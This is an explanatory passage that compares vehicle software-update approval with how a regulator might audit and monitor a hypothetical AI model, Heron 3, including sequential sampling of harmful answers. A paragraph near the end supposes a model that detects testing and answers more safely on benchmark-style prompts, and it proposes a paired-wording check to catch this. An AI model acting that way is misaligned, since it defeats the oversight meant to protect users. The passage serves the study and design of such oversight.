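The manufacturer first needs approval for its *software update management system*, the procedures it uses to document, assess and deliver updates. The approval certificate lasts up to three years. According to the software company itemis, the rules cover both updates installed in a workshop and those sent over the air. If an update fails partway through, the manufacturer must be able to restore the earlier version or put the car into a safe state.

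An *RXSWIN* (Regulation X Software Identification Number) links the software to its approval. In an example from the testing company UL, the number for steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, begins with "RX79" and continues with the manufacturer's own version code. An inspector can read the number from the car and look it up in the manufacturer's register, which lists the corresponding software versions and data for checking their integrity, such as hashes.

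UL recommends a unique number for each software version. The regulation requires a new number only when a change leads to an extended or new approval, so several versions can share one. An inspector needs both the number and the register to know exactly what is installed.

Before each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether it affects the approval. It asks whether the approval documents would need changing, whether the old test results would still cover the car, and whether the update adds or alters a function. Suppose the Larch gets three updates:

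| Update | Effect on the approval | Identification number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a crash in the music app | None | Unchanged |
| Tidies the steering code, with identical behaviour in the manufacturer's tests | Probably none, but the manufacturer must record its reasons | Probably unchanged |
| Lets lane-keeping steer at higher speeds | The old tests don't cover the new speeds | New number after the authority extends the approval |

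If the update changes anything in the approval documents, the manufacturer must tell the authority. The authority then decides whether to revise the documents, extend the approval after further checks, or ask for a new application. But the manufacturer first judges whether the update changes anything relevant, much as aircraft companies classify their own minor changes. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that it doesn't, the authority may never hear about the update.

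The number also comes from the car's own electronics. The regulation requires protection against tampering, but a dishonest manufacturer could still make altered software show the approved number. Gambling regulators avoid this problem by checking a slot machine's program independently of the game.

### Checking Heron 3 in the same way

An AI regulator could start by auditing how Heron 3's developer releases changes. Before approving the model, inspectors could watch the developer turn the evaluated checkpoint into a running service, then try to load an unsigned prompt and check whether the servers reject it. After approval, they could visit unannounced, pick 20 recent changes at random and trace each one from its author to the live system. Three years between visits would be far too long, because a developer that changed Heron every week would make about 156 changes between them.

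The regulator could check Heron's weights more thoroughly than vehicle inspectors can check Larches. Any two Larches differ slightly and wear out, whereas copies of the weights can be identical to the last bit and don't age. If trustworthy software hashes the weights on every server, the regulator can check every copy instead of a sample. The prompts, filters and routers would still need their own checks.

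Families would also need a different definition. Cars with the same engine and pollution controls usually pollute in similar ways, but Heron variants with the same weights may not behave alike. Variants in a family should therefore also have the same prompt and filters, unless a bridging test shows that a difference doesn't matter.

The regulator could test what ordinary users receive by recruiting volunteers, as vehicle authorities do with car owners, and having them send test questions from their own accounts. The provider might treat an inspector's account differently. The volunteers should include free and paying customers in several countries, using the website, the phone app and other companies' products that run on the model. The regulator should record whether the product's memory was on, because earlier conversations can affect the answers.

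In-service checks of AI models shouldn't copy the rule that excludes badly treated cars from testing. A car manufacturer isn't responsible for an owner who removes the exhaust filter, but an AI developer's safeguards are supposed to work against people who try to get around them, so the tests should include hostile requests as well as ordinary ones.

Sequential sampling would still save work, with answers taking the place of cars. Suppose Heron gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the test prompts when evaluators approved it, and the regulator wants to know if the rate has risen by two points, to 3.2%. In a method devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, the tester keeps a running score:

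- A harmful answer adds ln(0.032/0.012), or about 0.98.
- A harmless answer adds ln(0.968/0.988), or about −0.0205.
- The service fails if the score reaches 2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94.

These limits keep both kinds of error to about 5%. The model would pass after about 144 harmless answers in a row, and fail if four of the first 50 answers were harmful. On average, the tester would need roughly 300 answers if the rate was still 1.2% and 250 if it had risen to 3.2%, compared with about 550 for a test of fixed size. The tester must draw the prompts at random from a large, secret set.

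A separate surveillance office could run the same test through hosts and resellers, without telling the developer or the office that approved Heron. The quota for cars wouldn't work well here, because one test per 40,000 users would mean 12,500 tests for a service with 500 million users, and most would repeat the same check on the same system. It would make more sense to set a minimum number of tests for each variant and each host, then add tests after every major change.

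Surveillance also has to catch models that detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. The tester could send each request twice, once in the style of a benchmark and once in an ordinary conversation. If Heron refused 98% of harmful requests in the first form and 85% in the second, the regulator would have good reason to investigate, even if both figures met the required minimum. The difference in wording could explain some of the gap, so the tester should compare this gap with the one in the original evaluation.

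The biggest difference from cars is how quickly the product can change. A provider can change Heron for everyone in minutes, whereas a manufacturer can't secretly replace every Larch on the road overnight. If the provider served an unapproved version for six hours in a 30-day month, a single test at a random time would have less than a 1% chance of falling in that period, but about six hourly tests would. The regulator would need to run small, frequent tests for changes and save the full safety test for alarms and random days. It could also sample the provider's logs to cover the time between tests.

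Another laboratory can still examine a Larch the day after it fails a test, but a provider could replace a failing version of Heron before anyone repeated the test. The provider should therefore have to keep every version it has served, with its full manifest, for an agreed period.

AI models can also be fixed much faster than cars. A provider that has rehearsed a rollback could withdraw a bad version the same day, so the regulator could set deadlines in hours instead of the 26 weeks that can pass before car repairs begin. The provider should still have to search its logs for people who received harmful answers before the rollback, because the rollback protects only later users.
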